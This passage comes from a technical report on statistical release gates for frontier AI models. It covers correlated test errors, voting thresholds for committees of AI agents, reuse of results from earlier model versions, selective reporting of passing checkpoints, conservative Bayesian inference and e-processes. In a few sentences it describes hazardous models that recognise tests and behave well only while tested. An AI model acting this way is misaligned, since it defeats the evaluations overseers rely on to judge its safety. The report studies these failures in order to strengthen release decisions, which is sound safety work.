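The second method does not use the hidden-score model. The team collects models it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable, and fixes the tests and a shortlist of gates without looking at those models. It then runs the tests and counts how many models of each class pass each gate. From these counts, it calculates an upper limit for *q* and a lower limit for σ at each gate, using exact binomial confidence limits. With *J* gates there are 2*J* limits, so the team allows each limit an error probability of δ/(2*J*) to keep the total chance of any error to at most δ. It puts the limits into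 the precision formula and chooses the most lenient gate whose guaranteed precision meets the target. The guarantee still applies after this search because all the limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Such a certificate requires a very large amount of data. Suppose the team wants 99 per cent precision with 95 per cent confidence, has 20 gates on its shortlist and faces 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one. If it has already shown that the gate lets through at least 30 per cent of acceptable models, Pollanen calculates that it needs about 221,000 labelled unacceptable models, none of which may pass the gate. If the gate lets through only 9.7 per cent of acceptable models, as the 5,182-test suite does, the number rises to about 682,000.

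With equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable models, the first figure falls to about 2,200 by the same formula, which is still far more than any developer of frontier models could collect. A developer could make unacceptable models by planting faults, but the certificate is valid only if the labelled models represent those the gate will screen, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Using many checkpoints from one training run doesn't help either, because they aren't independent observations. The certificate also doesn't cover a model the team later picks from those that passed.

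### Voting thresholds for committees of AI agents

A related study has much more data because its cases are short questions. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 language models to approve or reject items with known answers. The models cast 174,384 votes on whether evidence supported a claim, a mathematical solution was correct, a program worked or an answer was true. A committee accepts an item if enough members approve, so each vote acts as a test and the required number of approvals is the gate.

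Li and Hai use the same one-factor model but allow different correlations for good and bad items. They multiply the odds that an item is bad by the loss ratio, which gives the same product that determined the choice of gate for the checkpoints. They prove that raising this product never makes the best threshold more lenient. Dependence between tests can also change the best threshold. In the checkpoint case at *L* = 1, the gate with the lowest expected loss is 10 of 12 for independent tests, 11 of 12 at a latent correlation of 0.2 and 12 of 12 at 0.4.

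The measured correlations between openly available models from different families were high, averaging about 0.6 for both good and bad items. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking it three times and taking the majority barely reduced the loss. Even with infinitely many members, each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote would keep between 21 and 90 per cent of a single member's error rate over most of the measured range of correlations.

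To test whether this knowledge improves decisions, Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half the items and chose thresholds for the other half. On their scale, simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing a threshold to suit the losses from each type of error, but assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account reduced it by a further 1.73 (95 per cent interval 0.68 to 2.33), to 50.77. These last two methods chose different thresholds in 41 per cent of cases.

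Costs therefore mattered more than dependence in the study, but the study covered only cost-weighted odds from 0.25 to 4. Dependence probably matters more at a strict release gate. In the checkpoint case, where those odds are 49, a planner who assumed independence would choose a 10-of-12 gate and lose 26.4 if the correlation were 0.4, compared with 7.4 for the best gate.

Different correlations for good and bad items can also make a perfect result less convincing than a near-perfect one. Li and Hai give an example with nine members, each of whom approves 75 per cent of good items and 25 per cent of bad ones. When errors on bad items are more strongly correlated, nine approvals can be weaker evidence of quality than eight. A hazardous model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them would produce the same pattern. Developers who suspect such concealment shouldn't assume the strictest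 gate has the highest precision.

### Estimating the correlation

Li and Hai estimated latent correlations from how often two models voted the same way on items of the same kind. A release team could estimate the correlation between two tests in the same way, using models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose each test misses 30 per cent of unacceptable models. If the tests are independent, 9 per cent of these models pass both. The share rises to about 11.5 per cent at a latent correlation of 0.2 and about 14.2 per cent at 0.4. The team finds the correlation that matches the share it observes passing both tests, a method statisticians call tetrachoric estimation.

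The difference between 11.5 and 14.2 per cent is small, but in the checkpoint case it raises the expected number of false releases from 0.4 to 4.3. With a single pair of tests, a team would need roughly 600 labelled unacceptable models for that difference to equal two standard errors. Twelve tests form 66 pairs, so fewer models might be enough, but the pairs don't provide independent evidence because they share tests.

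The method also fails when nearly every result is the same. Li and Hai excluded from their summaries any pair in which a model approved less than 5 or more than 95 per cent of items. A test with Pollanen's false-alarm rate of 5 per cent flags 5 per cent of acceptable models, which is at the edge of the range they kept. Li and Hai also had to adjust 77 per cent of their estimated correlation matrices to make them mathematically valid.

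Public leaderboards have many scores but don't identify which models are acceptable, and pooling acceptable and unacceptable models makes test results correlate even if the tests err independently within each class. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of acceptable models, which pass each test 95 per cent of the time, and unacceptable models, which pass 30 per cent of the time. The results of any two tests then have a correlation of about 0.45 across the pool, because acceptable models pass each test more often. If few models on a leaderboard are dangerous, its scores also contain little information about whether dangerous models pass several tests together.

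Studies of public benchmarks show how hard such correlations are to interpret. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with others of the same format than with others on the same subject. Correlations also depend on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment scores weakened from −0.45 to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40.

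A leaderboard entry may also be the best of several private attempts. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that outsiders see only the submitted score, not how many related models the developer tried or how correlated those models' scores were.

Public scores can still help check the form of the model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated how well language models did on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation and fitted poorly, while three explained 77 per cent. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, and both were negatively correlated with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. Some of this structure may come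 from mixing different kinds of model, but it casts doubt on the assumption that every pair of tests in a suite has the same correlation. Pollanen acknowledges that real suites may have several partly shared sources of error, which his calculations don't cover.

Labelled answers let analysts compare errors directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with known answers and measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This keeps two accurate models from looking similar merely because both are usually right. For a release gate, analysts can similarly count, among unacceptable models only, how often the tests miss the same ones. For developers who lack such labels but have an independent measure of harm that they kept out of the suite, Pollanen suggests dividing the models by that measure and estimating the correlation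 within each group. Developers would then need separate evidence that the measure tracks the harm they care about.

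## Using evaluation results from earlier versions

A developer reviewing a new model usually has test results from several earlier versions. It can average these with the new results to get a more precise estimate, or use them as a baseline and try to show that the new version is no worse than the last. Correlation between versions makes the average less informative but the comparison more precise.

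### Why related versions get similar results

Versions often share weights and training data. A developer may continue training an old model, train a new one on text generated by an old one, or merge several models into one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how unsafe behaviour can survive further training or pass to later models through generated text or merging.

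Developers also reuse tests, so an unrealistic scenario or a wrong answer key distorts the results for every version in the same way. Models that can tell when someone is testing them may also behave better in tests than in use, and this difference may recur in each version.

Results from different versions can also look alike because developers select which ones to report. A developer that tests many checkpoints and reports only one that passes will show a pass for every release, however hazardous the checkpoints were. New tests can remove a shared blind spot, but selective reporting continues until someone records every attempt.

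Most measurements of shared error concern wrong answers to questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, models from the same company agreed more often on their wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points among 349 models and 2 points among 71. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points in the larger set. When a Llama vision model and the text model it was built on were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, so shared error may become more common as models improve.

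Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

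The evidence that a shared family matters is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of questions, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Faulty answer keys explained little of the shared error. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the items, and removing them changed the average error by about 5 per cent.

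A release decision depends on a different correlation, the one between errors in test-based hazard estimates for successive versions. A developer would need an independent measure of each version's actual hazard to estimate this correlation. The calculations below use 0.5 only as an illustration.

### Averaging results across versions

Suppose the developer has one score for each of *n* versions. Let *s* now be the standard error of a single result, and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average combines *n* variances of *s*² with *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ*s*², all divided by *n*², which simplifies to

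*s*²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

For ten results at ρ = 0.5, this is 0.55*s*². Ten independent results would give 0.1*s*², so the correlated ones are worth only 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent results. More versions hardly help. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of language models that act as judges, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example. (Pollanen's warning against effective numbers applies to gates. For the variance of an average, the conversion is exact.)

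Correlation between results makes their average less precise, which raises the cut-off. Under minimax regret, a decision-maker who gives false releases about 100 times the weight of false holds requires a score of at least 1.64 standard errors. If a single result has a standard error of *s*, the average of ten correlated results has a standard error of 0.74*s*, so the cut-off is 1.22*s*. Someone who assumed the results were independent would set it at 0.52*s*. A model with no net benefit would then pass 24 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, and the largest regret would be about 4.3*s*, seven times the largest regret under the correct cut-off.

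Estimates of ρ can also mislead. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had an estimated correlation of 0.52, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But the calculation pooled relevant and irrelevant packages, which inflates the correlation just as pooling acceptable and unacceptable models does. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for items with the same true state.

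The formula for the average also assumes that all the versions share one true value. Suppose nine harmless versions precede a highly hazardous one. In the running table, releasing a harmless model gains 40 and releasing a highly hazardous one loses 60, so the ten versions have an average net benefit of 30. With a standard error of 40, a correlation of 0.5 and a cut-off of zero, a developer using the pooled score would release the hazardous version 84 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent using that version's own score.

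Real models do change this much. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, including increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that, over a longer period, error rates on its automatically generated questions fell from 75 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 29 per cent for GPT-5.2, although some weaknesses persisted.

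An evaluation score can stay the same between versions even when the reason the model fails has changed. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examined why AI agents fail at long hacking tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled to discover a protocol it needed, but that explanation did not apply to Gemini 3.7. A developer that treats an old model's failure to complete an attack as evidence of safety should therefore ask whether the same obstacle would stop the new model.

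A simple condition indicates when an old result is worth including. Suppose the true value changes between two versions by an amount with mean zero and variance *d*², independently of the errors in the scores. The average of the two scores then estimates the new version's value with an error variance of *s*²(1 + ρ)/2 + *d*²/4. This is smaller than *s*², the variance from using the new score alone, only if

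*d*² < 2*s*²(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the typical change has to be smaller than *s*. At ρ = 0.9, it has to be smaller than 0.45*s*, because the old score adds little new information to make up for being out of date.

### Showing that a version is no worse

The right-hand side of that condition is also the variance of the difference between two versions' scores. Errors shared by both versions cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other, so correlation reduces this variance. The table compares the two uses of old results.

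| Correlation | Standard error of an average of ten | Standard error of a difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32*s* | 1.41*s* |
| 0.5 | 0.74*s* | 1.00*s* |
| 0.9 | 0.95*s* | 0.45*s* |

When ρ is above 0.5, a developer can measure the change between two versions more precisely than it can measure either version alone. Showing that the new version is no worse than the last one is then easier than showing that it is safe. If the developer already knows a lot about the last version from other evidence, the comparison may be enough. But if both versions have the same hidden dangerous capability, the difference between their scores will be close to zero and won't reveal it.

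Several regulators accept safety claims that compare a new system with an existing one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two older examples. American rules allow a simpler approval process for some medical devices if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires any change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's Code lets a developer avoid an independent external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. An online guide, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, adds that developers need not publish summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

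When each version is compared only with its predecessor, small increases in harmful answers can add up. For example, a developer might accept any version whose rate of harmful answers to a fixed set of attacks is at most 2 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Over ten releases, the rate could rise from 5 to 25 per cent without any version breaking the rule. Better measurement doesn't prevent this, because even a perfectly precise test would pass a version that was 1.9 points worse every time.

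Comparing every version with the same fully evaluated model would limit the total increase to 2 points, but correlation with that model probably weakens as versions move away from it. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and falls by the same factor at each step, it is about 0.35 after ten steps. The standard error of the difference is then 1.14*s*, larger than that of a direct measurement. The developer would then do better to evaluate the new model directly and make it the new reference only if it meets an absolute limit. Whether the EU's exemption permits drift also depends on whether a model that was itself exempt can serve as the next reference.

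### Picking the checkpoint that passes

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all too hazardous to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the release test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. A developer that keeps trying until a version passes can therefore have a false-release rate about eight times that of a single test.

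Correlation between versions lowers this figure but not the expected number of unsafe versions that pass, which is always 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The next table uses the hidden-score model that Pollanen applied to tests, with versions in place of tests.

| Latent correlation between versions | Chance that at least one passes | Expected number that pass | Average number that pass when any do |
|---|---|---|---|
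| 0 | 40% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 10 |

Which column matters depends on what the developer does with the versions that pass. If it releases only one of them, the false-release rate is the chance that at least one passes, and correlation lowers that chance. If it releases every version that passes over several years, the expected number of false releases is 0.5, whatever the correlation. High correlation then makes false releases happen less often but in larger groups, which is worse if ten hazardous models in use together would do more than ten times the damage of one.

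A regulator that wants to keep the overall false-release rate at 5 per cent over ten independent tries can allow each try a rate of only about 0.5 per cent, which raises the cut-off from 1.64 to 2.57 standard errors. If the results are positively correlated, this cut-off is stricter than necessary, so the regulator can rely on it without knowing the correlation, but the regulator does need to know how many versions the developer tried.

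Choosing the version with the best score also inflates the score the developer reports. If ten versions have the same true value and their errors are independent, the best score is on average 1.54*s* too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is on average 1.09*s* too high. The developer can remove this excess by retesting the chosen version on new tests, except for any error the new tests share with the old ones.

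### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and railways have long wanted to reuse evidence from older systems without reading too much into it. One way is *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution for the probability that a system fails on a given demand. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as 90 per cent confidence that this probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor then considers every prior that fits those beliefs, updates each one on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic conclusion.

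This resembles Manski's planner who guards against the worst average over a range of probabilities, except that the assessor looks for the worst case after seeing the results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points out that a prior's pessimism depends on the claim, the stated beliefs and the statistical model, so the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another.

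Littlewood and colleagues apply the method to a system that replaces an older one. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 89 per cent. In the remaining 11 per cent of cases, the new system could, at worst, always fail. Before any tests, its expected failure probability could therefore be as high as 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.111. Even if the assessor were certain that the new system was no worse, this upper bound would fall only to about 0.011.

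Testing the new system lowers the worst-case figure to 0.0051 after 10 tests without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000. The figure never falls below 0.001, because the assessor has not ruled out that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and the new one is exactly as good. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50 per cent chance of having no faults, the figure can fall further, to about 0.00004 after 10,000 tests without a failure.

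A developer of AI models may find it hard to justify 90 per cent confidence that a new version is no worse, because only five of the nine product families in the comparison of successive models improved. If the confidence in the example falls to 50 per cent, the figure before testing rises to 0.51, but 1,000 tests without a failure still reduce it to about 0.0013. Most of the assurance therefore comes from testing the new version itself, provided the tests are independent.

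Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This looks cautious but is optimistic, because the new system may have improved just enough to pass the tests without becoming reliable enough to use. In one example, both systems start with an expected failure probability of about 0.001. After 10,000 tests without a failure, this prior gives about 0.00008, whereas the conservative figure is 0.00014.

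### When clean tests lower confidence

The 1,000 clean tests are much weaker evidence if their results are correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a sequence of tests with two numbers, the probability *x* that a test ends in failure and the probability λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent and the system passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *x*)^*n*. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, and the system passes them all with probability 1 − *x* for any *n*.

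A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands would pass 46,000 independent tests only about 1 per cent of the time. If the tests were perfectly correlated, it would pass any number of them 99.99 per cent of the time. Salako and Zhao suggest that this might happen in practice because the tests may be easier than real use, or because whoever checks the results may be missing the failures.

It can be proved that if an assessor gives any weight to positive correlation between tests, the conservative confidence in the system eventually falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. As a simplified illustration, suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the system is good and fails on 1 in 100,000 demands. Otherwise it is bad and fails on 1 in 10,000. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is bad and the tests are independent, and a 5 per cent chance that it is bad and the tests are perfectly correlated.

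| Clean tests | Probability that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

At first, the clean results make the combination of a bad system and sound tests less likely. But even a good system should fail about five times in 500,000 independent tests, so if no failure appears in that many, the better explanation is that something is wrong with the tests.

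*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers, shows that this collapse doesn't happen if the software may have no faults, since fault-free software would pass every test. Confidence then levels off below certainty. If the assessor gives a 70 per cent probability to the software being fault-free and, for illustration, 5 per cent to positive correlation, the limit is about 93 per cent. In some of the paper's cases, a few early failures followed by a long run of successes eventually leave the assessor more confident than a flawless record does, because the failures make it less likely that the tests would pass software whatever its faults. However, this takes many more tests.

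### Where the analogy with AI fails

Salako and Zhao say that software for autonomous vehicles can't be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The same is true of frontier models, so developers can't be as confident in them as they could be in a simple reactor protection system.

A "better" version also means something different for AI models. A new reactor protection system does the same job in the same plant, ideally with fewer faults. A new AI model usually does more than the old one, so it can make fewer mistakes and still be more dangerous. Even an unchanged system can become unsafe in new surroundings. Littlewood and colleagues cite the guidance platform from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused on Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would put no more stress on it. A developer that gives an old model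 new tools, or lets it act without supervision, takes a similar risk.

The engineers' calculations also require tests that represent real use. An attacker searches for requests that work and shares them with others, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 random requests doesn't limit how often attackers succeed. A single failure rate also gives a rude answer the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon.

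No single method yet combines the two for successive AI versions, either. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model of correlated tests cannot represent software updates that remove or add faults. The calculation for a replaced system allows for such changes but assumes that tests are independent. A developer that reuses a test suite across related models has both changing faults and correlated tests, so it can use either calculation to check how fragile its confidence is, but not to certify a release.

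## Repeated releases, learning and the cost of delay

A developer applies the same release threshold to one model after another, and often to the same model more than once. OpenAI, for example, now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. A hold at either review may last weeks or be permanent, and the developer may or may not learn something useful during it. The running table assigns every hold a fixed loss of 40, regardless of how long it lasts or what the developer learns.

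Suppose, for illustration, that the developer can postpone the choice of threshold at a cost of *d* units in every scenario. Evaluators then find out the true scenario with probability π, and if they don't, the developer uses the middle threshold, whose largest regret is 20. The largest regret of waiting is *d* + 20(1 − π), which is below 20 only if

*d* < 20π.

A delay that adds 4 units of loss is therefore worthwhile if the chance of learning which scenario holds is more than one in five. But a developer minimizing expected loss shouldn't wait, because under the probabilities used earlier, even certain knowledge of the scenario would reduce expected loss by only 3.75 units.

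### Cumulative regret

Online learning, the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions, measures a rule by its *cumulative regret*, which is the rule's total loss over all reviews minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. If eight of ten models have low hazard, one moderate and one high, the permissive threshold loses 120 in total, the middle one 155 and the strict one 400. A developer who used the middle threshold throughout therefore has a cumulative regret of 35. This standard is easier to meet than the earlier one, which compared each decision with the best threshold for that particular model.

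A developer can also change thresholds as losses come in. In a standard method, the developer picks each threshold at random and lowers the probability of those that have done badly so far. If losses range from 0 to *M* and there are *N* thresholds, the expected cumulative regret after *T* reviews is at most

*M* √(*T* ln(*N*) / 2),

whatever order the scenarios come in. The total grows more slowly than the number of reviews, so the average regret per review shrinks towards zero.

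With the three thresholds and a largest loss of 100, the learning method's regret bound is about 234 for ten reviews and 741 for a hundred. Using the middle threshold every time guarantees a regret of at most 20 per review, or 200 over ten. The learning method has the better guarantee only over fourteen or more reviews, and few developers will review that many comparable models before the technology changes.

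### Seeing only what was released

The bound also assumes that the developer learns after each review how every threshold would have performed. In practice, nobody observes the harm that a withheld model would have caused. Computer scientists call this one-sided feedback problem *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they see repayments only from the applicants they accept.

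False holds leave little evidence, so excessive caution is hard to correct. Learners can still keep cumulative regret growing with the square root of the number of reviews, but they have to release some items they would hold on current evidence. A bank can afford to lend to a few doubtful applicants for this purpose, but hardly anyone would want a developer to release a suspected bioweapons assistant to test the suspicion.

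The problem is less severe if a developer can learn from tests and internal use. Employees who use a model for real work may discover faults that no benchmark covers. But they are poor stand-ins for attackers, so a model that behaves well inside the company may still help an outsider do harm.

Even with complete feedback, the bound would not be reassuring where an error could be catastrophic. If a highly hazardous release does 10,000 units of damage instead of 100, the bound is a hundred times larger. The strict threshold's regret never exceeds 40 per review, so the learning method would have the better guarantee only after about 34,000 reviews. The proof also assumes that later reviews can make up for the largest possible loss, which they can't if the loss is permanent.

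### Checking the evidence more than once

Checking the evidence repeatedly and releasing at the first good result makes false releases more likely, in the same way as trying one checkpoint after another. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies this in workflows where a language model writes an answer, a checker scores it and the model tries again. It proves that if a bad case has at least a 5 per cent chance of looking good at each check, regardless of earlier results, it is certain to pass eventually.

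Their remedy is an *e-process*, a running score for the evidence. It starts at 1 and can't be negative. If the case is bad, the score's expected next value is never higher than its current one, like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or worse. The probability that the score of a bad case ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. A developer who releases only when the score reaches 20 keeps the false-release rate to at most 5 per cent, however often it checks the score.

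In the earlier illustration, an acceptable model passes each test with probability 0.9 and a hazardous one with probability 0.6. The developer multiplies the score by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, after each pass and by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, after each failure. For a hazardous model, the expected multiplier is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1, so its score stays the same on average. Eight passes in a row bring the score to 25.6 and justify release. With one early failure, the model needs eleven passes. An acceptable model qualifies for release after about 14 tests on average. The developer can also add tests at any time without invalidating the guarantee, which a fixed requirement of 16 passes out of 20 doesn't allow.

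The calculation depends on a hazardous model having at most a 60 per cent chance of passing the next test, regardless of its earlier results. Correlated tests violate this condition. If all the tests shared the same blind spot, 60 per cent of hazardous models would pass eight in a row, and the developer would release them.

Cho and Sun can't assume that pass rates are known, so they build a pool of wrong answers that scored highly. They rank each new score against this pool and treat it as strong evidence only if few of those wrong answers scored as high. Their guarantee requires the pool to be at least as deceptive as the bad cases that will arise in the workflow. On a set of programming tasks, the method released fewer wrong programs too early than rules based on confidence or stable scores.

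The guarantee limits how often the workflow releases an answer when it can't reliably solve the task, not the share of released answers that are wrong. If the workflow can't reliably solve half the tasks and releases answers to half of the others, a 5 per cent limit still allows one in eleven releases to be on a task it can't reliably solve.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, address that share directly. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5 per cent of the answers its medical assistant releases to fail an automatic check. Their method keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 possible confidence thresholds, and the hospital uses the most permissive threshold that the evidence has certified. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers then never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as more answers are released,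 so the guarantee is loosest at the start.

Under stable conditions and with an error parameter of 5 per cent, the formula in the paper limits the expected wait for certification to about 72,000 answers if the threshold has a margin of 2 percentage points. Halving the margin quadruples the wait. The total number of answers the method holds back unnecessarily has an upper limit that doesn't grow with time. This is a much better regret bound than the square-root one, although it counts only lost releases, and it is possible only because the automatic check covers every answer, including those the hospital never releases.

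Both methods control single outputs, so they are a poor fit for deciding whether to release a frontier model. A hospital assistant produces thousands of similar answers that a program can check against fixed rules, whereas a developer releases a few models a year. The developer also has no checker that can tell whether a model is too hazardous, and no large pool of past models that looked safe but turned out to be dangerous. Khosravi and Huo chose their guarantee because an average can't undo an incident, but even their guarantee permits a 5 per cent failure rate. These methods could still limit what a released model does, for example by deciding which of its actions need a human's approval.

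### Delay as time for safety research

Whether a longer hold reduces the danger depends on what people do with the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who wants to promise, during a period of rapid AI progress, that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is an estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up.

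The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety and research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2. Development takes 18 months at full speed and 30 with the permitted delay. Both promises can therefore be kept only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the central estimate. If a shorter lead over the rival reduces the permitted delay to four months and the ceiling stays the same, the requirement rises to 0.78.

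That figure is a minimum, because it leaves no compute for building the models. Gan also finds a plan that works when productivity is 0.69 of the central estimate. The developer spends a year on safety research alone and then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. Since the available compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. The plan leaves an 8 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed benchmark. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

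These numbers, like those in Gan's study of compute shares, rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and many forecasters would put the 75 per cent far lower. The structure of the argument is more useful than the percentages. In Gan's model, going slowly does not by itself make each step to a stronger model less dangerous, and it adds months of exposure to the current one. Delay helps only through what people learn during it, so a developer who holds a model and learns nothing adds exposure without making the next step safer.

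### A speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) drop the deadline and distinguish two ways of learning. People learn by doing, because wider use of a technology reveals its effects, and by waiting, because some facts emerge with time alone. Wider use is risky because it is irreversible in their model, but waiting delays the benefits.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator faces a company that knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because the company gains more from success or suffers less from harm. They prove that no policy has a better worst case for the regulator than an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator works out how widely it would deploy the technology given its own information, and forbids the company to deploy it more widely. It revises the limit as evidence arrives. The company may deploy more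 slowly, and the regulator then does at least as well, because a company this willing to take risks slows down only when caution also benefits everyone else.

The limit is also the only such rule that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon. This matters for release thresholds because a company that expects a regulator to abandon a threshold has less reason to comply with it. By contrast, the share of users recommended under minimax regret for a staged release was a single number, with no provision for changing it.

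The paper has no calibrated example, so it gives no figure for how fast is too fast. It considers the worst case over what the company knows and wants, but the regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being harmful, so anyone who rejects expected loss because the probabilities are missing will have the same problem here. The assumption of irreversibility suits published model weights, which anyone can copy. It is too strong for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw access, though not the knowledge users have already gained.

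### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. If the developer withholds the weights, well-funded attackers may steal them, imitate the model or use a foreign one. Small organisations that need protection may have none of these options and have to wait.

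Whether withholding a model favors attackers or defenders depends on how quickly each group finds a substitute. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so withholding gives attackers an advantage. If each group's chance of finding a substitute is constant over time, immediate release raises the probability of having the capability after one year by about 39 percentage points for attackers and about 50 for defenders. The baseline rates are assumptions, and the advantage would reverse if defenders found substitutes faster than attackers.

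Faster substitution doesn't settle whether to release, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes and gain nearly the full benefit of open weights, and the developer can't recall copies. Each of the four policies is best for some values of Commey's 13 uncertain inputs, and how often each is best depends heavily on the ranges chosen for those inputs. Counting scenarios in Robust Decision Making has the same problem.

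Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's baseline for attackers and an illustrative six-month window, defenders who need three months on average succeed about 74 per cent of the time, while those who need a year on average succeed about 32 per cent of the time. The same window may therefore be valuable to a browser company but nearly useless to a hospital.

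Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more confident about this policy. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a patch, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender's result depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, so giving both a better model doesn't help and may do harm.

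A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each difficult step has a 0.2 probability of success in each round with the old model and 0.5 with the new one, and that distributing a finished patch takes one more round.

| Who has the new model | Average rounds until the patch is out | Average rounds until the exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 10 |
| Both sides | 7 | 4 |
| Defender only | 7 | 10 |

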